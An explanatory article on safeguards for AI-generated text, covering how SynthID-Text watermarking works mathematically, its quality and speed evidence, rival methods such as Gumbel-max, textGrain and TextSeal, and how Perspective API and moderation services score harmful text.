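# Safeguards for AI-generated text: SynthID watermarking, Perspective API toxicity scores and cloud text moderation

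## What watermarks, toxicity scores and moderation services each do

Companies that offer text-generating AI to the public use two kinds of safeguard. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers cannot see it, but a detector with the right secret key can test for it. A harm classifier scores how likely a text is to be abusive, dangerous or otherwise unwanted. Perspective API, from a Google-linked research team called Jigsaw, is a well-known classifier for online comments. Moderation services run by AI companies and cloud providers cover a wider range of harms.

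Google and Jigsaw launched the toxicity classifier Perspective on 23 February 2017, before the watermarks described here (Roberts, *Check Out Alphabet’s New Tool to Weed Out the ‘Toxic’ Abuse*, 2017). In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a keyed watermark for the output of OpenAI's GPT models in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. In October 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reported that Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, was already marking the Gemini chatbot's answers. The EU has required AI providers to mark generated content since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older models (Anthropic, *How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). OpenAI is adopting text watermarking, but its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes it as an early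 technology with significant limitations. Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### From prompt to publication

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a comment on the council's plan to close a library, then posts the draft under a local newspaper's article about the plan.

A company running a chatbot can send a user's prompt to a moderation service, a hosted classifier that returns harm categories and scores, before the model answers. OpenAI's free service returns a yes-or-no flag for the whole text, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. A guard model, which is a language model trained or prompted to classify text against a written safety policy, can do the same job. Developers can also request OpenAI's scores in the same call that asks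 for the model's answer. The model then writes its answer regardless of the scores, so a developer who wants to stop a bad prompt has to check it in a separate call first.

Then, as the model writes, the software adds the watermark by the way it picks each word. Nothing at this step judges the content, so the software would mark a threat the same way it marks the library comment.

The moderation service can classify the draft as it classified the prompt. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, and advises developers to use the scores to inform their own policies, not to block text automatically. Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them, but OpenAI's scores for a streamed answer arrive only when the answer is complete, by which time the reader may have seen all of it.

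The reader now pastes the comment into the newspaper's website, where a different organisation takes over without knowing about the earlier checks. Jigsaw built Perspective for this stage. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, describes a model that learned from hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers. The model scores a new comment by its similarity to those that people called toxic or likely to make someone leave a conversation. The newspaper decides how to use the score. It might hold the comment for a moderator, show the score to the writer during typing, or let readers sort comments by score. Even a tool that only sorts the queue is useful to a newsroom like The New York Times, which tested an early version when its team was reviewing about 11,000 comments a day before publication and could open comments on only about a tenth of its articles.

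The newspaper could also test the comment for a watermark, since the pattern survives copying and pasting. It would need a detector, and access to these is limited. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations.

Researchers have also used Perspective away from live traffic, to score large collections of text, including the output of language models under evaluation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) notes that whatever the tool misses affects the published result, which may be a model's safety score.

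### Origin and harm

A watermark is evidence of where a text came from, while toxicity scores and moderation services are used to judge whether it is harmful. The library comment is watermarked but harmless. A threat has no watermark if a person wrote it, or if it came from a model whose operator never switched watermarking on. A newspaper that deleted every watermarked comment would remove the library comment and keep both kinds of threat.

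The harm classifiers also measure different things. Perspective's toxicity score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, which depends heavily on tone. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers advice on committing illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as the example. A politely worded guide to shoplifting should therefore get a low toxicity score and a high illicit score.

Watermarks can help expose harmful uses of a model that depend on hiding its involvement. Aaronson argued that most of the misuses he could think of are of this kind. His examples were plagiarised essays, imitations of a person's style meant to incriminate them, and blogs flooded with seemingly on-topic comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Each comment in such a campaign can be civil and so pass a toxicity classifier, but a watermark in hundreds of them would reveal the campaign. This works only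 against people who use a watermarked model and leave most of its wording unchanged. Google's *SynthID* documentation states that the method is "not designed to directly stop motivated adversaries", though it can make misuse harder.

### How a model picks the next word

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the GPT models that Aaronson worked on had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software then samples from this distribution by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

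Anthropic uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose (the figures are invented) that the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.4, "grey" 0.4 and "windy" 0.2. Over many runs, "overcast" will come next two times in five. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. In bits, the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all the tokens. Here it comes to 1.52. Four equally likely tokens would give exactly 2, and a single certain token would give 0. Compare a sentence about Isaac Newton that has reached the word "Principia". If "Mathematica" now has a probability of 0.99 and one rival token has the rest, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the next token is nearly forced.

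Watermarking changes the source of the random numbers used to choose each token. The software computes them from a secret watermarking key and the few tokens just before, instead of using an ordinary random number generator. Dathathri and colleagues used the last four tokens. The choice looks just as random to a reader, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words follow them more closely than chance would explain. Anthropic, whose own watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same way, but a person who knows pi and has a record of the moves can work out where they came from.

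SynthID-Text uses a key to choose tokens through tournament sampling, which compares candidate tokens by their pseudorandom values. Its non-distortionary form keeps the next-token distribution the same when averaged over keys, so "overcast" still appears two times in five.

Each word the model chooses freely adds a little evidence of the watermark. A forced word, such as "Mathematica" after "Principia", adds none because the model would have written it under any key. Detection therefore improves with the length and entropy of the text. Aaronson could prove an upper bound on the number of tokens a detector needs for a given confidence, as a function of the average entropy, and reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for an OpenAI prototype. Factual answers and computer code offer fewer free choices than an essay, and proofreading offers fewer still because nearly all the words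 come from the original. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. If so, better models may be harder to watermark.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Watermark detectors and harm classifiers both give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at or above which the system flags it. A threshold's true-positive rate is the share of texts deserving a flag that get one, and its false-positive rate is the share of all other texts that get one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

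In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports a true-positive rate of about 80% for OpenAI's watermark on 200-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The table applies these rates to an imaginary batch of 10,000 such passages, 1,000 of them watermarked.

| | Watermarked | Not watermarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 90 | 890 |
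| Not flagged | 200 | 8,910 | 9,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 890 flags, 800 are right, which gives a precision of 90%. Precision depends partly on how common watermarked passages are in the batch, so the two error rates alone do not determine it. If only 100 of the 10,000 passages were watermarked, the same detector would flag 80 of them along with 99 of the others, and precision would fall to 45% even though the false-positive rate would still be 1%. A teacher or editor who reads "1% false positives" as "99% of flags are right" will overestimate the detector's precision most when watermarked text is rare.

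Editing also lowers precision by reducing the number of correct flags. Rijo gives a true-positive rate of 17% after a quarter of the words have changed. In the original batch, that would mean 170 correct flags and the same 90 wrong ones, a precision of 65%.

A detector with one threshold must classify every text as watermarked or not, however close the score. Google's detector for SynthID-Text can use two thresholds and return "uncertain" for scores between them. Dathathri and colleagues used a similar rule to hold the true-positive rate at 95% and the false-positive rate at 1% among the texts the detector did classify. The rule left some texts unclassified, which is a reasonable tradeoff when the alternative is a false accusation.

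The same arithmetic applies to harm classifiers, but the table's columns are harder to define. A provider's software either watermarked a passage or didn't, but whether a comment is toxic depends on who labels it. A toxicity classifier's error rates therefore measure its agreement with a particular set of human judgements. Toxicity benchmarks usually use labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* concludes that a good result on these benchmarks shows that a classifier follows the scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity.

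Developers often summarize a classifier's performance across all thresholds with one figure, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall, also called the true-positive rate, and a perfect classifier scores 1. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, a gap that a single accuracy figure for the whole service would hide. Part of the gap may exist because threatening harassment is rarer rather than harder to detect, since precision falls when real cases are few.

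### Other evidence of where a text came from

Signed file metadata is another way to record origin. When Claude produces an image in a supported format, Anthropic attaches a small cryptographically signed note to the file, following an open standard called C2PA that camera manufacturers also use. Anyone with a compatible tool can read the note without a secret key. However, OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, editing, converting or sharing a file can strip this metadata. A screenshot doesn't preserve it either. The library comment could not have carried such a note because it is free-form text, and copying it out of the chat window transferred only the words.

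Style-based detectors such as Pangram look for habits of phrasing. Anthropic gives AI models' overuse of "quietly" as an example. These detectors need no key or cooperation from a model's developer, so they can be tried on text from models that have no watermark. However, Dathathri and colleagues describe them as inconsistent, poor on kinds of text outside their training data, and possibly more likely to flag non-native speakers' writing as AI-generated by mistake. Google DeepMind was promoting a competing technique when it published that assessment, but style-based detection is inherently limited because it relies on a difference between human and machine prose that may shrink as models improve.

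A provider could also store everything its model writes and look up any disputed text. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in high-stakes cases such as law enforcement, but saw a privacy problem, since confirming that GPT produced a text could reveal how other people had been using it. A match also may not show that the model wrote the disputed text. A list of the first hundred prime numbers, for example, would appear in the database even if a person had written the disputed copy.

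A watermark avoids the need for such an archive, but each key tests for only one provider's mark, so Anthropic's key cannot show whether another company's model wrote a passage. The European Commission (2026) lists interoperability, meaning that it is feasible to detect marks without depending on the provider, as one of five requirements for marking techniques. Without it, the newspaper would have to submit the library comment to each company's detector in turn. Even if every result were negative, a model with no watermark could still have written the comment.

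## How SynthID-Text puts a watermark into generated text

SynthID-Text changes only how the software draws each token, so the model needs no retraining and computes the same probabilities as before. In their *Nature* paper, Dathathri and colleagues divide the method into a seed generator and a sampling algorithm, which create the watermark, and a scoring function, which the detector uses.

### From the key to the g-values

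The software combines the watermarking key with the last four tokens using a hash function, which turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number is the seed for this one position in the text. Changing the key or any of the four tokens gives an unrelated seed.

The software then hashes the seed with a candidate token and a layer number, and converts the result into a g-value of 0 or 1, with equal chances of each. Every token in the vocabulary has one g-value per layer, and these values apply at only one position. "Grey" might have a 1 after "today is cold and" but a 0 after "sky was dull and". *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* (2026) points out that if g-values didn't depend on context, the watermark might disfavour some ordinary word everywhere, and users could notice. The method also works with g-values anywhere between 0 and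 1, which is the version *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) describes, but Dathathri and colleagues mainly used 0 and 1.

### The tournament

*How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) uses the phrase "The weather today is cold and" with four possible next words. The table has Raschka's probabilities and invented g-values for three layers.

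| Next word | Probability | g in layer 1 | g in layer 2 | g in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For three layers, the software draws 2³ = 8 candidates from the model's distribution, so a likely word can appear several times. In Raschka's example, the eight candidates are cloudy, grey, overcast, grey, gloomy, overcast, grey and grey. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the word with the higher g-value in each pair wins. Ties are broken at random.

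Suppose the pairs follow the order above. In layer 1, cloudy beats grey, overcast beats another grey, and the second overcast beats gloomy. The last pair is two greys, so grey goes through. In layer 2, overcast beats cloudy, while the other overcast ties with grey and loses the coin toss. In layer 3, grey beats overcast, and the software writes "grey".

"Grey" had a g-value of 0 in layer 1 and advanced only because it was paired with another copy of itself. Such pairings are more common for likelier words, so a token the model is almost certain to choose carries almost no watermark. "Grey" won with g-values of 0, 1 and 1, which average two thirds. Words chosen without the key would average one half, so a detector looks for a higher average across the whole text.

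### The rule for one layer

Once the software has computed the g-values, the candidate draws and the coin tosses that break ties are still random. Each token therefore has a new probability of winning, which a short formula gives for one layer with two candidates.

Let p(x) be the model's probability for token x. The chance that the two draws produce x and a different token y, in either order, is 2p(x)p(y). Token x then wins with probability

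(1 + g(x) − g(y)) / 2

This equals 1 if only x has a g-value of 1, 0 if only y has one, and ½ if they tie. Multiplying the two expressions gives p(x)p(y)(1 + g(x) − g(y)). If y is x itself, this becomes p(x)², which is the chance of drawing x twice, so the expression covers that case too. Adding it up over every possible y gives the new probability:

p′(x) = p(x)(1 + g(x) − P₁)

Here P₁ is the total probability of all tokens with g = 1. In layer 1 of the weather example these are overcast and cloudy, so P₁ = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The formula multiplies their probabilities by 1.65 and those of grey and gloomy by 0.65. The next table shows the results for these g-values and for the opposite ones (1, 0, 1, 0), for which P₁ is 0.65.

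| Next word | Original | With g = 0, 1, 0, 1 | With g = 1, 0, 1, 0 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.50 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.495 | 0.105 | 0.30 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.0975 | 0.2025 | 0.15 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.0825 | 0.0175 | 0.05 |

The first set of g-values makes "overcast" the most likely word, and the second lowers its probability to about 10%. The two resulting distributions average to the original one. This works for any set of g-values because the opposite set is equally likely and the two multipliers, 1 + g(x) − P₁ and 1 − g(x) + P₁, add up to 2. Averaged over all possible g-values, each token keeps the probability the model gave it. Dathathri and colleagues call this property single-token non-distortion.

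A provider may use one key for millions of answers, so its users never see an average over keys. The changing context has much of the same averaging effect, since each new run of four tokens produces fresh g-values. At any one position, though, the probabilities can shift a lot. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* calculates that a single layer can move a word with a 5% chance, such as "cloudy" here, to anywhere between 0.25% and 9.75%. The article argues that this probably doesn't make the text worse, because an ordinary random number generator with a fixed seed goes further and determines every choice in advance, which nobody regards as damage. The comparison is convincing as long as each position has its own seed, but it is weaker when the same four tokens come up again, which needs a separate remedy.

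### Thirty layers without a billion candidates

One layer leaves only a faint trace. When two different tokens meet, the winner has a g-value of 1 in three of the four equally likely cases. When a token meets itself, the figure is one half. If c is the probability that two draws match, found by adding up the squares of the token probabilities, the winner's average g-value is therefore

0.75 − 0.25c

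In the weather example, c is 0.365 and the average is 0.66, compared with 0.5 without a watermark. When one token has a probability of 0.99 and only one other token is possible, the average is only 0.505.

More layers give the detector more g-values for each token. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* cites tests on 100-token passages in which the true-positive rate rose from 4% with one layer to 88% with 28. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30. A 30-layer tournament, if run literally, would need 2³⁰ candidates, or 1,073,741,824 draws from the model's distribution, for every token.

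The one-layer formula makes those draws unnecessary. Each survivor of layer 1 comes from its own pair, so the survivors are independent draws from the new distribution p′. Layer 2 is then the same problem as layer 1, with p′ in place of p. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) sets out the whole tournament as a chain of such steps:

qᵢ(x) = qᵢ₋₁(x)(1 + gᵢ(x) − Pᵢ)

The chain starts from the model's own distribution, q₀ = p. Pᵢ is the total probability, under qᵢ₋₁, of the tokens with a 1 in layer i. After the last layer, the software draws a single token from the final distribution. This calculation is exactly equivalent to the tournament, and *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes it as the tournament's closed form. The *Nature* experiments kept the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so 30 layers would take about 3,000 probability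 updates instead of a billion draws.

With the three layers in the first table, the probability of grey goes from 0.50 to 0.325, then to 0.384, and finally to 0.614. Gloomy, which has a g-value of 0 in all three layers, falls from 0.15 to 0.011. *TextSeal* (2026) notes that tokens with high g-values in many layers gain probability exponentially. The last draw is still random, so the same key and prompt can produce different answers.

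*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* also proves that the new distribution at each step maximises the expected g-value minus a penalty for moving away from the previous distribution. The penalty is half the chi-squared distance, which weights a given change more heavily when it affects an unlikely token.

Averaging still restores the original distribution after any number of layers, because each layer's g-values are independent of those in the others. The average result of layer 30 equals the distribution that entered it, which on average equals the one that entered layer 29, and so on back to the model's own probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues prove this for two-candidate matches in their supplement.

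Later layers contribute less evidence than earlier ones. Each layer tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens, which makes two candidates more likely to match. In the weather example, c rises from 0.365 to 0.501 after layer 3. Dathathri and colleagues describe each layer as using up some of the available entropy. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) shows that expected detectability per layer falls in every existing watermark that stacks non-distortionary layers. It also reports that deliberately weakening each layer improved detection and resistance to edits.

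### Stronger watermarks and repeated contexts

The guarantee about averages holds only with exactly two candidates in each match. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, with three or more, which makes the watermark easier to detect but somewhat reduces text quality. With three candidates and the layer 1 g-values above, the probability of overcast would rise to 0.622 instead of 0.495. But the average over all sixteen possible sets of g-values would no longer match the model's distribution, because grey would drop from 0.50 to 0.483 and cloudy would rise from 0.05 to 0.054. Unlikely words become more probable and likely words less probable, whatever the key. Google chose the non-distortionary setting for Gemini.

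Even with two candidates, repeated phrases introduce a bias. Suppose the draft comment about the library closure contains "people in this town" twice, and each word is one token. The software would compute the same seed both times and favour the same next words. Averaging can't remove a bias that recurs within one answer, and earlier research found that such a bias can make a model repeat itself in a loop.

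The remedy is repeated context masking, in which the software keeps a record of the four-token contexts it has already used. When one recurs, the software draws the next token from the model's unmodified distribution, so the token after the second "people in this town" carries no watermark. The probability of any given complete answer, averaged over keys, is then the same as without a watermark.

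A developer can extend the record over the last K answers. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used K = 1, which clears the record after each answer. With this setting, two users who ask the same question may get answers with the same bias wherever the contexts match. They acknowledge that this reduces the diversity of answers to the same prompt, which could matter to someone who generates twenty drafts and keeps the best. A larger K protects diversity across more answers but leaves more tokens unmarked and requires more computation.

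### Settings in the open-source release

Google DeepMind (2024) announced plans in May 2024 to open-source the text watermark that summer. It became available on 23 October in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library for running language models, according to the company's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024). The table draws on that post, Google's developer documentation and *Utilities for Generation*, Hugging Face's reference manual for the library.

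| Setting | Default or recommended value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `keys` | 20 to 30 random integers recommended | The secret numbers, one for each layer |
| `ngram_len` | 5 recommended, at least 2 | The length of the context plus the new token |
| `context_history_size` | 1,024 | How far back the software looks for repeated contexts |
| `sampling_table_size` | 65,536 | The size of a table used to compute g-values |
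| `sampling_table_seed` | 0 | The random contents of that table |
| `debug_mode` | Off | Equal probabilities for all tokens, to test the watermark code |

The developer has to supply the first two. The number of keys sets the number of layers, and Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 to balance detectability and quality. The sample configuration in its manual has only nine, so a developer who copied it would get a weaker watermark. Anyone who read the manual could also use those keys to detect or imitate the watermark, which is why both companies advise storing the configuration securely.

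An `ngram_len` of 5 means four tokens of context and one new token, as in the *Nature* paper. Google says that a larger value makes the watermark easier to detect but more fragile. It is more fragile because of the hashing. At a length of 5, replacing one token changes the g-values of that token and the next four, and at a length of 9 it would affect nine positions. Detection probably improves because longer contexts repeat less often, so masking leaves fewer tokens unmarked.

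Google recommends a sampling table with at least 65,536 entries to keep the g-values unbiased, though larger tables need more memory. The manual lists no setting for the number of candidates per match. The library's detector works only with non-distortionary watermarks whose g-values are 0 or 1.

The software applies the watermark after the usual adjustments to the next-token distribution. These include temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities; top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens; and top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability. At least two tokens must remain for the tournament to have any effect, so a developer who sets top-k to 1 to get predictable answers will get text without a watermark.

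Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* is a separate package for reproducing the research. Its configuration is fixed, and its hash function is not guaranteed to be cryptographically secure. Google DeepMind warns against using it in production and refers developers to the Transformers version.

### Evidence on quality

In the largest test, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, both well within the 95% confidence intervals. Dathathri and colleagues calculated each rate as a share of all thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the two rates must add up to 100%, and the lower thumbs-down rate is hardly separate evidence.

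Because the test was large and randomly assigned, a large loss of quality in ordinary chats is very unlikely, but the test could have missed a rare fault. If the watermark had spoiled one answer in 10,000, it would have spoiled about 1,000 of the roughly 10 million watermarked responses but lowered the thumbs-up rate by at most about 0.01 percentage points, which is as small as the difference the researchers attributed to chance. Harm confined to a small group of queries, such as those in one programming language, also may not show up in the overall rate. People can only mark down errors they notice, so an answer with a plausible but wrong date might still get a thumbs-up.

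The ratings also couldn't reveal a loss of diversity, because each user judged one answer without seeing what others received. Dathathri and colleagues separately measured how much the wording of different responses overlapped, and found that the watermark made them more alike.

In a smaller test, Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model from Google, answered 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of English questions that call for explanations several sentences long. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and could declare a tie.

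| Aspect | Preferred watermarked | Preferred unwatermarked | Tie | Watermarked share without ties (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and coherence | 369 | 328 | 2,303 | 52.9% (49.2–56.7) |
| Relevance | 358 | 325 | 2,317 | 52.4% (48.6–56.1) |
| Correctness | 450 | 460 | 2,090 | 49.5% (46.3–52.8) |
| Helpfulness | 793 | 751 | 1,456 | 51.4% (48.8–53.9) |
| Overall quality | 859 | 805 | 1,336 | 51.6% (49.2–54.1) |

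None of these differences is statistically significant, and four of the five slightly favour the watermarked answers. The test could still have missed some harm, since the interval for correctness includes the possibility that raters prefer the unwatermarked answer in nearly 54% of the comparisons that aren't ties. The test also covered only one model and one kind of English question, so it is weak evidence about poetry, legal drafting or long pieces of code.

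Dathathri and colleagues also found no significant difference on standard benchmarks or in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Google DeepMind funded and carried out the work, and Dathathri and colleagues disclose that seven of them have filed patent applications on the method. Google DeepMind has released the data from the side-by-side test, so outsiders can check that part of the analysis, but they would need Google's records to check the Gemini experiment.

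### Evidence on speed

The researchers tested latency by running Gemma 7B-IT on four of Google's v5e AI chips. Generating a token took 15.527 milliseconds without the watermark and 15.615 with a 30-layer watermark, an increase of 0.57%. This would add 44 milliseconds to a 500-token answer, too little for a reader to notice. The extra work per token doesn't grow with the model, so the percentage increase should be smaller for larger models. But these are averages from one hardware setup, so they don't show occasional long delays or how a busy service would perform with thousands of simultaneous users.

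Many commercial services also use speculative sampling, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. This complicates watermarking because two models are involved in choosing each token. Dathathri and colleagues offer one method that preserves the full strength of the watermark but may slow generation, and a second that preserves speed but may make the watermark harder to detect. They tested the second method with Gemma 2B proposing three tokens at a time to Gemma 7B, which accepted about as many proposals as it did without a watermark.

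## Choosing among watermarking methods

SynthID-Text has several alternatives, most of which also hash a secret key with the last few tokens. They differ in the sampling rule, which uses the model's probabilities and the keyed random numbers to choose each token. This rule affects the quality of the text, the variety of answers to a repeated prompt, the strength of the evidence for a watermark and the amount of computation.

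### Red-green lists

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the first methods in 2023. At each position, the key splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, typically half the tokens, and a red list. The software then raises the probability of every green token. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* gives the rule as

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(δg(x))

where g(x) is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1.

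In the weather example, a δ of 1.1 triples the weight of green words. If "overcast" and "cloudy" are green, the probability of "overcast" rises from 0.30 to 0.53 and that of "grey" falls from 0.50 to 0.29. Other green lists favour other words, but the shifts don't cancel out. Averaged over all six ways of choosing two green words from the four, "grey" drops from 0.50 to 0.476 and "cloudy" rises from 0.05 to 0.056.

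This distortion matters most when one token is nearly forced, like "Mathematica" after "Principia". When the right and wrong tokens are on different lists, the wrong token's average probability rises from 0.01 to 0.016. A larger δ makes the surplus of green tokens easier to detect but causes more of these errors. But the method takes little computation, and the text keeps some variety because the software still draws each token at random.

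### Gumbel-max

Aaronson's method, now usually called Gumbel-max, gives each token a keyed random number r between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability.

| Next word | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.305 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.00002 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.122 |

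The software writes "overcast". "Cloudy" has a higher r, but its low probability gives it a large exponent, which shrinks the result. Over many keys, the software chooses each word at a rate exactly equal to its probability, so the method is non-distortionary. The chosen words tend to have a high r, which a detector can test for. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* shows that this selection rule is the most powerful non-distortionary one for detectors that add up token scores of the kind Gumbel-max uses.

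The drawback is that the key and the context remove all randomness from the output, so someone who asks for twenty drafts of the library comment gets the same draft twenty times. Even with repeated context masking, the drafts would be identical up to the first repeated context.

### Why variety and detectability conflict

The weather distribution has an entropy of 1.65 bits. Gumbel-max removes all of it, because anyone who knows the key, the context and the model's probabilities can predict the word. Ordinary sampling removes none and leaves no watermark. The earlier three-layer tournament leaves 1.16 bits, and more layers would usually remove more entropy.

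*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a non-distortionary watermark can't give a detector more evidence per token than the entropy the key removes. A detector looks for a connection between the words and the key. Randomness independent of the key makes answers vary but adds nothing to that connection. Every non-distortionary method must therefore divide the same entropy between variety and evidence, though some waste part of it. Red-green lists aren't subject to this limit because they can also give up some quality.

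### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, sets the division directly. Its entropy budget, β, is the fraction of each token's entropy that the key may remove. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the algorithm:

1. The key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and fills a table with random scores. The table has a row for each block and a fixed number of equally likely columns.
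2. The software links blocks to columns so that high-scoring pairs become more likely. Each block and column must keep its overall probability, and the link may use at most β times the token's entropy.
3. The key selects a column. The software then draws a block from that column and a token from that block, using fresh random numbers.

In an example with two blocks and two columns, block A contains grey and gloomy, with a total probability of 65%, and block B contains overcast and cloudy, with 35%. Without a link, block A has a 65% chance in either column. With a budget of about 4%, its chance could be 80% in one column and 50% in the other, which still averages 65%. The distribution is correct on average, and a repeated prompt can produce different answers. Practical settings are much larger. Sander and colleagues tested 256 blocks and 256 columns, with budgets from 25% to 75%.

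The second step slows generation because it can't start until the model has produced its probabilities, and the model can't begin the next token until the software has chosen the current one. Sander and colleagues measured a delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their own implementation and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a minimal version. By comparison, *TextSeal* reports about 31 milliseconds for one pass through a model with 9 billion parameters.

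Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Gumbel-max in predictable text. Suppose that a fraction n^(−u) of a text's n tokens still carries the watermark after editing, and that the model has a chance of about n^(−v) of choosing a token other than the most likely one. As n grows, a good enough test can detect Gumbel-max if 2u + v is below 1, while textGrain with a fixed number of columns requires 2u + 2v to be below 1. These conditions are the same when v is 0, so textGrain's disadvantage appears only as the text becomes more predictable, as computer code often is. The limited number of columns causes this disadvantage, since the proof includes a toy method that has the same entropy budget but avoids the problem. These results apply to very long texts, so they don't give a detection rate for a 200-token answer.

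### TextSeal's two keys

Meta's TextSeal, published in May 2026, restores variety to Gumbel-max output by adding a second key. For each token, the software picks one of the two keys at random and applies the Gumbel-max rule with it. By default, it picks the second key 10% of the time. Each key preserves the model's distribution on average, so the mixture does too.

At any one position, a repeated prompt can lead to at most two different tokens, but the differences add up over the whole answer. If the keys disagree at 50 positions in the first key's answer, the chance of getting that exact answer is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

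The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it averages the scores from both keys. When the software uses the keys equally often, averaging halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2.

TextSeal recovers some detection strength by weighting tokens by their entropy. A small language model estimates how uncertain the choice of each token was, and the most predictable token in a passage counts one tenth as much as the least predictable. *TextSeal* reports that weighted detection takes 0.115 milliseconds per token and uses 1.4 GB of graphics memory, while unweighted detection takes 0.007 milliseconds per token. Sander and colleagues found that weighting raised the detection rate of every watermarking method they tested by 4 to 23 percentage points on 200-token answers.

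### Which method detects more

Most of the comparisons come from teams that have their own method to promote. OpenAI has said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" approaches such as SynthID-Text, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

Meta's researchers reported in *TextSeal* that their method "strictly dominates" SynthID-Text in detection strength. They generated 400-token answers to 1,000 ELI5 questions with Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model, and varied both methods' settings to compare detection at similar levels of variety. However, they used entropy weighting to detect TextSeal and a plain significance test to detect SynthID-Text. They did not use SynthID-Text's trained detector because it doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate. Part of TextSeal's lead may therefore come from the detector rather than the sampling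 rule.

Five months later, much of the same team published different results in *TextSeal2*, this time using unweighted scores for every method and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows the percentage of 200-token answers detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with all methods adjusted to equal variety.

| Method | Ordinary generation | Speculative sampling |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89 | 50 |
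| TextSeal | 81 | 71 |
| textGrain | 89 | 67 |
| TextSeal2 | 91 | 89 |

SynthID-Text beats the first TextSeal in ordinary generation, so the earlier claim of strict dominance is hard to sustain. The first TextSeal does better with speculative sampling, where the last token in each round of checking usually replaces a rejected draft token. These last tokens made up 37% of the text, and the older methods mostly marked them with a different key from the draft tokens, which weakened the combined signal. TextSeal2 reuses the random numbers left over from the draft, so one test covers the whole text.

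TextSeal2 also replaces the random choice between keys. It merges the two keys' numbers into one set and blends that with fresh noise, so the detector no longer averages a useful score with a useless one. Meta's researchers ran this comparison too, and reconstructed textGrain because OpenAI hasn't published its code. In the speculative test, they gave textGrain the same drafting procedure as the other older methods. With OpenAI's own procedure, textGrain reached 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round.

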